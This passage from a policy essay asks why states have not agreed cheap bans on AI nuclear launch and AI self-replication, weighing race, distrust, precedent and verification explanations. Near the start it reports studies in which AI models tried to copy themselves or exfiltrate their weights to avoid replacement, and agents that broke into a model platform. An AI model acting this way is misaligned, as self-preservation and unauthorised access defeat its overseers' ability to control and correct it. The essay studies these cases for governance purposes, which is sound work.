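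The evidence on that second question is thinner. Air and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues (2025), who gave models control of a cluster of computers and put them under operational pressure. More than half of the models attempted to replicate. Meinke and colleagues (2024) found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning that their developer would replace them. Both teams designed the situations to bring out such behaviour, so the results don't measure how common it is in ordinary use.

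Even so, the results make the Beijing wording hard to adopt as it stands. On a strict reading, models that anyone can download are already "able to copy" themselves, and no government can recall every copy. A ban on the act of unapproved copying would avoid this problem. The companies have also released stronger models since May 2026, and these would probably succeed more often than the models tested.

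### The response to the 2026 incidents

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many governments responded by moving towards measures other than a ban on self-replication, although the break-in was likely to prompt such a ban if any event would.

In September 2026, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asked for mandatory testing, shared reporting of serious incidents and a possible oversight body. It refers to AI systems "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". More than 27 heads of state and government signed it within a week, according to AI Safety Connect. They were reacting to break-ins, not to AI systems copying themselves and escaping, which may be why they asked for testing and reporting.

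The White House chose a voluntary accord, which Trump signed with the heads of leading AI companies on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. The accord left open the possibility of turning these steps into law later (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

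In November the leaders of nine countries, including France, Britain, Japan and Canada, signed a declaration in Paris with nine companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Neither the United States nor China signed. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) commits the developers to mechanisms that can shut down model operations "within their control". An unapproved copy on someone else's computer would be outside their control, so the commitment does not cover the case that a ban on self-replication is meant to address. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French Center for AI Safety, which helped launch the *Global Call*, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power.

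Some legislators want outright bans, but on broader targets than self-replication. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills against superintelligent AI in the United States and Britain. Representative Ro Khanna planned another US bill, which would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*).

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the American superintelligence bill. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a new federal agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. The summary does not mention self-replication. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has the traits the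 bill would ban. The same objection applies to the Beijing wording. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence. Such agreements would demand far more of a leading AI power than a promise to prevent unapproved copying.

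## The case that unagreed cheap bans count against the race explanation

If rivalry explains why there are so few AI agreements, the United States and China should find it easiest to agree on bans that wouldn't change either country's position in the race. The nuclear and self-replication bans fit that description, but neither has become a treaty, which suggests that something besides the race is preventing agreement.

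### The argument in steps

1. Suppose that fear of falling behind is the main thing that stops states from agreeing to bans on AI.
2. Then states should agree to a ban that would cost them no ground.
3. The two bans would cost the leading AI powers almost no ground.
4. States have not made either ban binding.
5. So something other than fear of falling behind is blocking these two bans.
6. That other obstacle may block costly bans too, so their failure is weaker evidence for the race explanation than it looks.

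The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* defend something close to step 2. They call red lines "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree", because even rival governments want to avoid disasters that cross borders. Their examples include the Biological Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, both from the Cold War. Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* adds two recent agreements, a UN convention against cybercrime and a treaty on ocean conservation.

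These treaties show that rivals can agree on some things, but not that they will sign every treaty that requires them to give up little. Somebody has to want a treaty enough to spend years negotiating it, and a ban on something nobody plans to do may seem to bring little benefit. A supporter of the nuclear ban could answer that it would bind later governments, which may be more tempted by automation than today's. That benefit is real but distant, so governments may not give it much weight.

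Step 3 has more support, at least for the nuclear ban. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, a democratic leader who proposed to trust AI with nuclear war could expect to be removed from office, and authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to let anyone else make big decisions. The ban may still have hidden drawbacks. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, warns that fear of being left behind may push a state to automate more of its nuclear forces.

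Step 4 is true, but it would be false without the word "binding", because the United States and China have already endorsed the nuclear ban in a joint statement. The argument also rests mainly on the nuclear case, because no government seems to have proposed the self-replication ban.

### Who has come close to making it

Nobody appears to have published the argument in this form. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks came closest in late 2023, in Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*. Before President Biden met President Xi that November, news reports suggested that the United States wanted an agreement to keep autonomy out of nuclear command and control, or at least a formal dialogue about it, but it got neither. Deeks pointed out that the United States had already made this promise on its own, so it would not have had to "give up" anything.

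The failure to agree surprised people because they had expected this part to be easy. Joe Wang, a former National Security Council staff member, called an agreement to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons "the lowest-hanging fruit", according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023).

A second failure that year is better evidence for the argument. In February 2023 the United States published a voluntary political declaration on military AI, with a promise of human control over nuclear weapons. By November it had deleted that promise. Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department official responsible for arms control, said many governments had welcomed the promise but the subject needed much more discussion. The United States did not want the promise to become a "stumbling block" for states that might otherwise endorse the declaration.

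By then 45 other countries had endorsed the declaration, among them Australia, Germany and Libya, but not China. Most of these countries are not competing to lead in AI, and the declaration would not have bound any of them. The US government still thought the nuclear promise might deter some governments. Fear of falling behind China or the United States is an unlikely reason for that, but Deeks could not tell which governments besides China had objected, or why.

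Deeks concluded that even narrow binding agreements on military AI would be very difficult to obtain, which is close to step 6. But Deeks did not reject the race explanation, and attributed the difficulty with China to low trust and the problem of verification. A year later China accepted the joint statement on human control, so whatever stopped Xi in 2023 was not permanent, at least for a promise that neither side could enforce.

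A November 2026 paper from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, describes an algorithm launching a nuclear weapon as a scenario that governments have found "relatively easy to disavow", though they have made no formal commitment to renounce it. The obstacles it lists to agreements on AI and nuclear risk include domestic politics, a wish to stay flexible while a technology is new, and commitment problems, in which a state cannot convince others that it will keep its word. Commitment problems are hard to separate from rivalry, because a government is least likely to trust the word of a rival.

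Other writers criticise the race explanation on grounds that don't depend on the failure of cheap bans. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, deny that the United States and China are in a true race, or in one worth running. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* treats talk of a race as the problem because it undermines international cooperation. Lucero's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*, written after the two governments held formal talks in May 2024, attributes their lukewarm statements to differences in how they govern AI at home.

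Researchers may not have studied the costs closely enough to make the argument. *AI Red Lines*, a research agenda posted on the Alignment Forum in November 2025, still left two of the necessary questions for future work: what each red line would cost, and which ones geopolitical rivals could accept.

### Bessent's remark

The most direct official support for the argument comes from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November 2026 that the Trump-Xi understanding on human involvement has "nothing to do with competition" (Reuters, carried by AsiaOne). In the same interview, he called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, so he does think the race matters. If even he sees no competitive disadvantage in keeping a human involved, step 3 looks sound for the United States.

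But the remark weakens step 4, because Bessent was describing an agreement. If Trump and Xi agreed to human involvement because it had nothing to do with competition, they did what the cost version predicts and accepted a rule that would not slow either country down. Trump behaved similarly in September, when he agreed to the incident channel but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

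To use the remark against the race explanation, we have to ask why the two leaders released nothing in writing. If competition is irrelevant, it can't be the reason. But they may simply have lacked time, since by early December they had had only two weeks.

Bessent also had a reason to present the understanding as separate from the race, since he was listing it among the achievements of Trump's trip. He had linked the two in a May interview with CNBC (2026), saying he did not think the countries would be having the same discussions if China were far ahead. A government might think a rule would not hurt its competitive position and still be willing to discuss it only while it is ahead.

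### Which version of the race explanation it damages

The argument is strongest against the version of the race explanation in which states refuse bans because the bans would slow them down. Under that version, a state has no reason to refuse a ban that would not slow it down. Someone who holds it must therefore find a less obvious way that these bans would slow states down, or accept that there is another obstacle to agreement.

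The unagreed bans barely weaken the distrust version of the race explanation, which never implied that states would agree to a ban because it required them to give up little. Deeks suggested that one reason could be reactive devaluation, in which people think less of an offer because an adversary made it. China might like the idea of keeping autonomy out of nuclear command and still become wary when Washington proposes it. Deeks added that the promise may have been less attractive to Beijing because the United States had already made it. On this view, a ban that requires a government to give up nothing new can be harder to agree on, because that government has no concession to offer its rival.

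The argument's first step is also ambiguous. "The main thing that stops states" could mean the main obstacle to every ban, or to most of the bans that people care about. Fear of falling behind could be the main obstacle to a limit on training larger AI models and have no effect on a ban on automatic launch. Steps 2 to 5 refute only the claim about every ban. States' failure to agree on a ban that requires them to give up little does not prove American politicians wrong when they cite the race as a reason not to slow the industry down.

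In step 6, the other obstacle may or may not block bans that require states to give up a lot, depending on what the obstacle is. If governments withheld support from resolution 80/23 because they thought it was too broad, their objection is to that text and needn't apply to a treaty on anything else. But if the obstacle is that they can't check whether a rival is complying, it could be a bigger problem for a ban that requires them to give up more, since the rival would gain more by cheating.

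### An example with two obstacles

A made-up example shows how the race could matter a great deal even though cheap bans fail for other reasons. Suppose obstacles unrelated to the race block any ban with probability 0.6, while the race blocks a cheap ban with probability 0.1 and a costly one with probability 0.9. Assume too that the two kinds of obstacle are independent.

States agree to a ban only if neither obstacle blocks it. The probability that they agree to the cheap ban is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so it fails with probability 0.64. For the costly ban, the probability of agreement is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, so it fails with probability 0.96. The table shows what happens if we remove one kind of obstacle.

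| Illustrative case | Cheap ban fails | Costly ban fails |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of obstacle | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| No race | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| No other obstacles | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Ending the race raises the cheap ban's chance of success from 36% to 40%, and the costly ban's from 4% to 40%. The race hardly matters to the cheap ban, but anyone who generalized from that ban to the costly one would badly underestimate the race's effect.

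The other obstacles still matter for the costly ban, which would fail more often than not even without the race. But removing only those obstacles would raise its chance of success from 4% to just 10%. In this example the race is the larger obstacle to the costly ban, and the failure of the cheap ban is not evidence against that.

The assumption of independence is doubtful because rivalry may cause some of the "other" obstacles. For example, governments that distrust each other are less likely to let in inspectors. Suppose that ending the race also cut the probability of the other obstacles from 0.6 to 0.3. Each ban would then fail with probability 0.3, and the cheap ban's chance of success would rise from 36% to 70%. Rivalry would then be a large obstacle even to the cheap ban, as the distrust version holds.

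### How far the evidence should change our minds

The failure of a cheap ban is strong evidence against an explanation only if that explanation made failure unlikely. As another illustration, someone might give even odds to two explanations, one in which only the race blocks bans and one in which other obstacles do.

Suppose a cheap ban has a 0.1 probability of failing if the race account is right and a 0.6 probability if the other-obstacles account is right. Someone who starts with 50% belief in each account should raise their belief in the other-obstacles account to about 86% after seeing the ban fail, since 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.6) is about 0.86.

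But 0.1 suits only the cost version of the race explanation. Someone who thinks that distrust can also sink a cheap ban might put the probability of failure under the race explanation at 0.5. The result is then 0.6 / (0.5 + 0.6), or about 0.55, so the failure barely changes this person's view. The disagreement is mostly about how often rivals would refuse a ban when they would lose nothing by agreeing to it, which the ban's failure doesn't settle.

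The evidence is weaker still because the Beijing statement and Mexico's resolution are both less than three years old, and treaties often take longer than that even when there is little opposition. If the absence of a treaty by December 2026 was 90% likely under the race account and 95% likely under the other, then seeing no treaty by that date should raise confidence in the other account only from 50% to about 51%.

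The two bans are also not separate pieces of evidence, because the same governments would have to agree to both, and one government's general dislike of AI treaties could stop both. Applying the first calculation twice would therefore raise belief in other obstacles too far, to 97%.

States rarely restrict a technology before either side has it, so a ban on self-replication would have been unusual in any case. Canfil (2019), in *Controlling Tomorrow*, uses data on agreements since 1850 to examine why. Secrecy makes it hard for the leading state to see how close its rivals are, so it tends to want limits only if it suspects its lead will be short. This is partly a race explanation, but it fits a valuable technology better than it fits an AI system copying itself without permission, which no government seems to want.

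## The case that rivalry blocks even cheap bans

Someone who thinks rivalry explains the missing AI agreements can answer the argument from cheap bans in two ways. To defend the cost version of the race explanation, they can deny that the bans are cheap, because a treaty needs exact wording and some wordings would take away things that armed forces and companies want. To defend the distrust version, they can accept that a state would lose nothing by keeping a ban and explain why it would still refuse the ban if a rival had to sign too.

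### Three ways to write each ban

Negotiators could turn each ban into a narrow, a middle or a wide rule.

| Ban | Reading | What it would forbid | What a state might give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Narrow | An AI system ordering nuclear weapons to fire | Automatic retaliation |
| Launch | Middle | Any AI in the chain of decision | AI that compares options for a leader or helps carry out the order |
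| Launch | Wide | Any part of NC3 without human control, including warning and planning | Fast automated analysis, depending on what "control" means |
| Self-replication | Narrow | Copies that nobody controls | Very little |
| Self-replication | Middle | Any copy that a person has not individually approved | AI agents that run computer services unattended |
| Self-replication | Wide | Any AI system that starts another or is able to copy itself | Teams of AI agents, and some safety tests |

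### Automatic retaliation and the narrow launch ban

Even the narrow launch ban would remove one option with a military purpose. A state may fear that an enemy will launch a surprise attack to kill its leaders before they can retaliate. The enemy gains much less from killing them if the state can arrange for its missiles to fire anyway.

The Soviet Union built a system for this purpose, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand, and first tested it in 1984. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* describes how it worked, drawing on Valery Yarynich, who helped build it. Officials first had to switch it on during a crisis. It then used seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors to check for signs of a nuclear explosion. If it found them, it tried to contact political and military leaders, and if nobody answered, the conditions for retaliation were met. According to The National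 Interest's *Dead Hand*, command missiles would then take off from hardened silos and transmit launch instructions to the surviving missiles.

Accounts differ on whether a person still had to act before Perimeter launched missiles. An ABC News article reports that the system wasn't totally automatic, and an article in War on the Rocks says it passed launch authority to a lower-level official when it could not reach the leadership. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* says the system would have launched all the remaining missiles, and does not mention that official. Yarynich's account probably deserves the most weight because he worked on the system, but it covers the original design. A Russian commander said in 2011 that Perimeter was on "combat duty", and a former commander said in 2018 that it had "even been improved".

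A narrow ban would not affect Perimeter if a human officer still makes the last decision. Even without the officer, Perimeter might fall outside the ban, since a few sensors and some fixed rules may not count as AI. But if Russia has automated the last step with something that does count, the ban would take away a working part of its deterrent. Outsiders can't tell which is true, so we should be less confident that the narrow ban would be a small sacrifice for Russia than that it would be one for the United States.

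Automatic retaliation has had American supporters too. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two deterrence specialists, argued that faster attacks were leaving American leaders too little time to detect a strike, assess it and respond. They concluded in Air University's *America Needs a Dead Hand* that the country may need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". The system would follow response decisions that people had made in advance, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019).

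Most other specialists disliked the idea. One reply, also in War on the Rocks, argued that the pair had misjudged the nuclear threat and expected too much of automation, and called an autonomous command system "a recipe for disaster". In *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, Lowther (2019) acknowledged that the response was mostly critical and said the pair had chosen a provocative title to draw readers to the subject. The proposal came from two analysts, and American policy has moved in the opposite direction, so it shows only that a serious person can want what the narrow ban would forbid.

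A government can also get most of the benefit without AI by authorising officers in advance to retaliate if they lose contact with their leaders, which is roughly what Perimeter did on Yarynich's account. This is dangerous in its own way, but the narrow ban would allow it. A machine adds only the assurance that no officer will hesitate. As the first War on the Rocks article points out, that assurance could be useful for aggression as well as defence. A government might seize territory and warn that its automatic system would answer any nuclear strike. Its rivals would then have a strong interest in a ban, which it would have a reason to refuse.

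### What the middle and wide launch bans would cost

The middle reading, which would keep AI out of the whole decision chain, would rule out much of the AI use in nuclear command that the largest nuclear powers have shown interest in. ORF reproduces a comparison of American, Chinese and Russian sources on this subject by Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network. In the American sources, the aim is to support decisions with advanced technology. The Chinese ones treat command and decision-making as a major area for AI, and some of the Russian ones mention planning for retaliation.

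The American, British and French pledge does much of the same thing, but states give up less under it because it requires human control and involvement in critical actions without excluding AI from them. States could therefore agree on something close to the middle reading and still use AI for advice.

The wide reading also covers early warning. Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that existing systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and that AI could improve how they process and verify the information. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command called AI and machine learning "now integral" to its mission because they help it interpret vast streams of data. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, quotes the remark as a warning in his speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear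 War* (2026). He fears that the speed of these tools will leave people too little time to oversee key decisions and the plans behind them.

Both sides of that disagreement appeal to safety. ORF argues that processing information better could reduce false alarms and might prevent an accidental launch. If so, a state that gave up AI in early warning could lose some safety as well as some military advantage.

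The wide ban could also affect conventional forces. In October 2024 the previous commander said that AI could help integrate conventional and nuclear capabilities. If the two share sensors and networks, a strict rule for NC3 would restrict equipment that a state also uses in conventional war. This seems to me too serious a restriction to dismiss, and the best argument that a wide launch ban would matter in the race.

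It is less clear how large the loss would be today. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI. The Pentagon is concentrating on intelligence analysis, planning, operations and office work, and has used AI in recent operations in Iran. Still, a government may refuse to give up an option before it knows what the option is worth. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) considers this obstacle real but often overstated. Armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so negotiators have more time to write useful rules than the pace of AI research suggests.

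### What the self-replication bans would cost

The three readings of this ban would treat Air and colleagues' chain of copies across four countries differently. A narrow ban on uncontrolled copying would allow the experiment, because the researchers could stop the chain and did. A ban on copying without approval for each copy would forbid it, because one instruction led to three copies. A wide ban would also forbid it, unless negotiators exempted research.

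Under the narrow reading, a state has to pay for safeguards but gives up almost nothing useful, except possibly a cyberweapon. An intelligence agency might want an AI agent that spreads through an enemy's network without waiting for instructions, as some computer worms already do. No government appears to have asked for an exemption for such a weapon, and most would worry about it spreading back to their own computers. But a state that wanted such a weapon would have a competitive reason to refuse even the narrow ban.

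The middle reading would interfere with ordinary business. Companies start and stop copies of their models all day as demand changes. Conventional software can do this, so a ban on AI systems copying themselves need not affect it. The ban would interfere when a company puts an AI agent in charge of the service, as Shanghai AI Laboratory's researchers do in their tests. Suppose the agent starts 2,000 copies of itself a day and a person takes 30 seconds to approve each one. The approvals would take about 17 hours of work a day, which a large company could staff. The delay would be a bigger nuisance, especially if demand rose suddenly at night, and a company whose government allowed blanket approval would have an advantage.

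The wide reading would affect the race much more. A coding agent may divide a large job among several other agents that run on the same model. The model's file stays on the company's servers, but the first agent has started more copies of itself. A rule that counted this as replication would outlaw a common and useful way of working. It could also outlaw safety tests like those of the UK's AI Security Institute. An exemption would permit the tests, but a developer could then describe a commercial system as an experiment.

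### What a narrow text would solve

Negotiators could avoid most of these sacrifices by defining both bans narrowly. They could forbid AI systems from ordering a nuclear launch without restricting their use in warning systems, and forbid AI copies that escape control but not teams of agents. The leading AI powers would then give up little, except possibly in automatic retaliation and cyberweapons.

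A defender of the cost version might answer that states give up little under a narrow text because it does little, since a leader could still follow a machine's bad advice. States have also written definitions that suit them. Breaking Defense reports that China counts a weapon as autonomous only if no human oversees it and nobody can shut it off. This lets China support a ban on autonomous weapons that would exclude the vast majority of the systems an army might want to build. A rival may see little point in a treaty on those terms.

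This is a fair point about the value of a narrow ban, but a ban that does little would not slow anyone down. The cost version can explain why nuclear-armed states disliked resolution 80/23, whose first paragraph uses the wide reading. It does not explain why none of them offered a narrow treaty instead. To explain that, a defender of the race explanation has to turn to the distrust version.

### Relative gains

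Diplomats sometimes fail to agree even on texts that would require almost nothing new. According to Perry World House, the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed outcome document, although its chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles, which already bound the members. Rivalry is one possible reason, but the conference works by consensus, so any one member could have blocked the document.

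One way that rivalry could have this effect is through relative gains. A government that thinks it may one day have to fight a rival cares about how much the rival gains from an agreement as well as how much it gains itself. Let *V* be a state's own gain from a ban, *W* its rival's gain, and *k* a number that measures how much the state minds falling behind. The ban is then worth

*V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

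to the state. Suppose keeping the ban costs nothing and makes both countries safer, with a gain of 1 for the first state and 3 for its rival. If *k* is 0.3, the ban is worth 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.4 to the first state, and it should accept. If *k* is 0.6, the ban is worth 1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.2, and it should refuse a ban that would have made it safer for free.

The launch ban could plausibly benefit some states more than others. A state with strong missile defences, or a good chance of destroying its enemy's forces in a first strike, benefits most if its enemy gives up automatic retaliation. In January 2025 President Trump announced Golden Dome, a plan to strengthen American air and missile defences. At a meeting in Shanghai in 2024, Chinese experts told American experts that China's goal was to keep a credible ability to retaliate if struck first. A Chinese planner who worried about Golden Dome might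 hesitate to give up any means of guaranteeing retaliation. But this argument is hypothetical, and no Chinese official seems to have made it publicly.

A ban on self-replication could be harder on developers of open models, such as Alibaba's Qwen, than on developers of closed ones, such as the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. A treaty might make developers responsible for every uncontrolled copy, which would be a heavier burden for a company that had let anyone download its model. China might see such a rule as an American attempt to hold back Chinese companies. Negotiators could avoid the problem by making whoever runs the model responsible.

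Concern about relative gains cannot block every ban that requires no sacrifice. If both sides gain equally, *W* − *V* is zero and the ban is worth *V*, however much the two governments dislike each other. Defenders of this argument therefore have to show that the gains are unequal. This is easier to show for a ban that interferes with retaliation or open models than for a narrow ban on machines doing what neither government wants.

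### Fear of precedent

A government may also refuse a harmless ban because it expects the ban to lead to a harmful one. Once it has accepted that international law can limit AI, it may find the next proposal harder to turn down. Suppose a harmless ban is worth 1 to a state, but signing it raises the chance of a later ban, with a loss of 100, by two percentage points. The expected loss is 2, which is more than the gain of 1, so the state should refuse.

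The best evidence for this view is an American statement at the UN in 2025. According to Klare, when the United States voted against the general resolution on military AI, its delegation said the text risked starting down a path towards "centralized control over a critical technology". Klare connects this objection to Trump's call for the United States to win a race for global dominance in AI. The resolution was not binding and mainly asked states to keep discussing the subject, so the delegation was objecting to what might come later.

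The United States didn't give this reason for voting against the nuclear resolution. ORF's analysts interpret the major nuclear powers' opposition as an attempt to avoid future commitments. The votes against even discussing the subject again in 2026 fit that interpretation well. So does another part of the joint statement by France, the United Kingdom and the United States, in which they rejected any argument that the treaty banning nuclear weapons contributes to customary international law, the body of rules that bind states because most states follow them and accept them as law. The three governments plainly worry that a text they have not signed could one day limit them.

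Something like this has already happened to their voluntary promises. About a year after the American-Chinese statement, Mexico quoted those promises in its resolution and asked for more. A cautious diplomat could conclude that others will use every voluntary promise as a starting point for further demands.

But a state with no rival could also fear precedents, because it doesn't want other countries to regulate its industry. The United States voted for a similar resolution on military AI in 2024. In 2023 it also supported a resolution on autonomous weapons that the UN approved by 164 votes to 5, although American officials warned that the resolution should not undercut existing talks in Geneva. The United States was competing hard with China in both years. Rivalry may have made the Trump administration more suspicious of UN rules, but it can't explain the change of vote by itself.

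### Linkage and the 2024 suspension of nuclear talks

Linkage means making agreement on one subject depend on what a rival does about another. A ban that requires states to give up little can suit this tactic well. If Washington wants the ban more than Beijing does, Beijing loses little by withholding its agreement and may win a concession on another subject.

China did something similar with nuclear arms control in 2024. China and the United States had held consultations in Washington in November 2023, and the United States wanted another round. When a reporter asked about American complaints that China was declining, the spokesman Lin Jian said that the United States had kept selling arms to Taiwan despite repeated protests, and that China had therefore decided to "hold off discussion with the US on a new round of consultations" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson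 Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024*, 2024). He said talks could go ahead if the United States respected China's "core interests" and created the necessary conditions.

Liang (2024), in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*, lists the arms sales China complained about. Between December 2023 and June 2024, the United States announced approval of four packages together worth just over $1 billion, including aircraft parts, drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area before attacking. In April 2024 Congress also provided $2 billion in military financing for Taiwan. The State Department replied that China's decision to tie nuclear talks to arms sales "undermines strategic stability".

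Taiwan may not have been the only reason China suspended the talks. Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here’s Why*, points out that Lin also cited other American actions that had damaged trust. Kulacki, who works on East Asia for the Union of Concerned Scientists, thinks the earlier meetings had disappointed both sides. The Americans learned nothing new about China's nuclear plans, and the Chinese saw no sign that Washington would stop treating China as a strategic competitor. After the unofficial meeting in Shanghai, one experienced Chinese participant said he had "lost heart". If Kulacki is right, Taiwan was partly a convenient explanation for ending talks that China no longer found useful.

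Either way, the case supports the distrust version, because China refused even to talk, and talking would not have limited its arsenal. Talks might have revealed something about its plans, which Beijing saw as a drawback. The link to AI is weaker, because Lin attacked American restrictions on chip sales at the same press conference, and these bear directly on the AI race, but he did not give them as a reason for suspending the talks. Kulacki does count restrictions on technology among China's wider grievances.

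Political disputes have hindered other arms control too. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Perry World House names Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about China's nuclear build-up as key obstacles to extending it. The build-up bears directly on the treaty's subject, since a limit on American weapons matters more if China is building more. Only the war, a separate dispute, resembles linkage, and New START was not a cheap ban.

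### The 2024 statement

Four months after China suspended the nuclear talks, Xi and Biden affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, though they still disagreed over Taiwan, chips and much else. In September 2026, according to Lonergan, China again said in its account of Xi's visit to the White House that AI must stay under human control. Rivalry evidently doesn't stop these two governments from endorsing human control together.

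A defender of the distrust version can reply that the statement was acceptable because it created no legal duty, so neither government gave the other any leverage. On this view, rivals will endorse a ban that requires them to give up little, but will refuse to be bound by it. The record fits this view, but it also fits the view that governments avoid binding themselves on any new technology, with or without a rival.

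The Western pledge does little to show which of the two views is right. The United States, Britain and France have made the same promise about human control but have not turned it into a treaty among themselves. They are allies, so distrust of one another is an unlikely reason. But they would gain little from such a treaty, because the countries whose weapons they fear would not be in it. Their failure to write one is therefore weak evidence of how they would respond if Russia and China offered to join.

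### Whether the French and British votes count against rivalry

Britain and France also voted against resolution 80/23, though neither is a contender for first place in AI. A critic of the race explanation can cite their votes as evidence that something else drove the opposition. But both countries are American allies and have their own nuclear arsenals, and each of these facts weakens the critic's argument.

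The British and French votes against the nuclear resolution may not be independent of the American one. The three governments explained their votes in a single statement, so the votes are closer to one piece of evidence than three. But Britain and France don't always follow the United States, since they did not join it in opposing the general resolution on military AI. Among other American allies, Israel and Argentina also voted against the nuclear resolution, but Canada, Japan and South Korea abstained and Australia voted in favour, so having nuclear weapons seems to matter more than being an ally.

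Second, a country can be out of the AI race and still have a nuclear rival, as Britain and France do in Russia. In March 2026 President Macron announced plans to enlarge the French arsenal and to use it more actively to protect other European states. A government facing such a rival might resist limits on its nuclear command systems regardless of who led in AI.

The critic's point therefore counts against the claim that states refuse these bans because they fear losing the AI race, but not against the broader claim that nuclear-armed states resist limits because of their military rivals. A defender of the race explanation can adopt the broader claim, but then has to give up the usual story about the United States and China competing for the lead in AI. The broader claim also doesn't easily explain why Britain and France promised human control over critical nuclear actions in 2022 without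 asking Russia to promise the same.

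## The case that secrecy and verification are the obstacle

Even states that want the same ban may be unable to agree on how to check compliance. An inspector who sees enough to catch cheating may also see things that would help the other side in a war. This problem could block a treaty on AI and nuclear launch even if it required states to give up very little.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

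In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rival states seldom agree to limit their weapons. Weapons are expensive, and two rivals could often save the money by negotiating the same terms they would reach by arming. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. But inspectors with enough access would catch any cheating, so we also need to explain why states refuse to let them in.

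Their model has two states, A and B. B can build new weapons, and A watches B and can respond by attacking or by building weapons of its own. In each period they divide something they both want. Under an agreement, B doesn't arm and A gives B a better share in return.

If B cheats, it pays a cost *c* and gets the new weapons with probability *λ*. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability *τ*, which is higher if B admits inspectors. In slightly simplified notation, B keeps the agreement if

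*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλ*(*N* − *P*) − *c*

*S* is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or war. *N* is what B could obtain once it had the new weapons, *P* is what it would get if the agreement collapsed, and *δ* is a number below 1 that makes future gains count for less. The right side is B's temptation to cheat. The left side is the largest reward A can offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that B loses that reward by cheating. B loses it even if it succeeds in building the weapons, because A then learns about them.

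Suppose the whole dispute is worth 10. Without an agreement, there would be a war from which A gets 5.5 and B gets 4. War destroys the remaining 0.5, so *S* is 0.5. New weapons would raise B's share from 4 to 7. If *c* and *λ* are both 0.1 and *δ* is 0.9, the temptation is 0.9 × 0.1 × 3 − 0.1 = 0.17. The inequality then holds only if *τ* is at least 0.31. If A's spies and satellites already catch at least 31% of attempts, the two states do not need inspectors.

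If they catch fewer, B has to open up, and inspectors may learn where B is weak. Let *X* be what A could get by attacking after the inspections. An agreement is safe for B only if

1 + *δX* − *c* + *δ*[*λN* + (1 − *λ*)*P*] ≤ *T*

where *T* is the value of the whole dispute, here 10, and 1 is the value of one period. The left side combines what A could get by attacking with what B could get by expelling the inspectors and arming. If the two add up to more than *T*, no division can satisfy both states. In the example, *X* can rise from 5.5 to about 5.8. Inspections that catch 40% of attempts and raise *X* to 5.7 would work, but inspections that catch 40% and raise it to 6 would not.

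When spying is not enough, the main condition is therefore

*τ*(min) ≤ *τ*(max)

Inspections can work only if the monitoring needed to deter B from cheating is no more than B can safely allow. If inspections revealed only whether B was complying, the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. The obstacle is that inspectors would also learn B's other secrets.

Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results hold when both states can arm. They expect the trade-off to be worst when the banned item is small, quick to make and similar to permitted items, and when a state keeps it near other secrets. For example, a ban on producing material for nuclear bombs is easier to check than a ban on making that material into bombs, because the plants that produce it are few and large. A state could do the weapons work at many military bases and disguise it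 as ordinary explosives testing.

### The historical evidence

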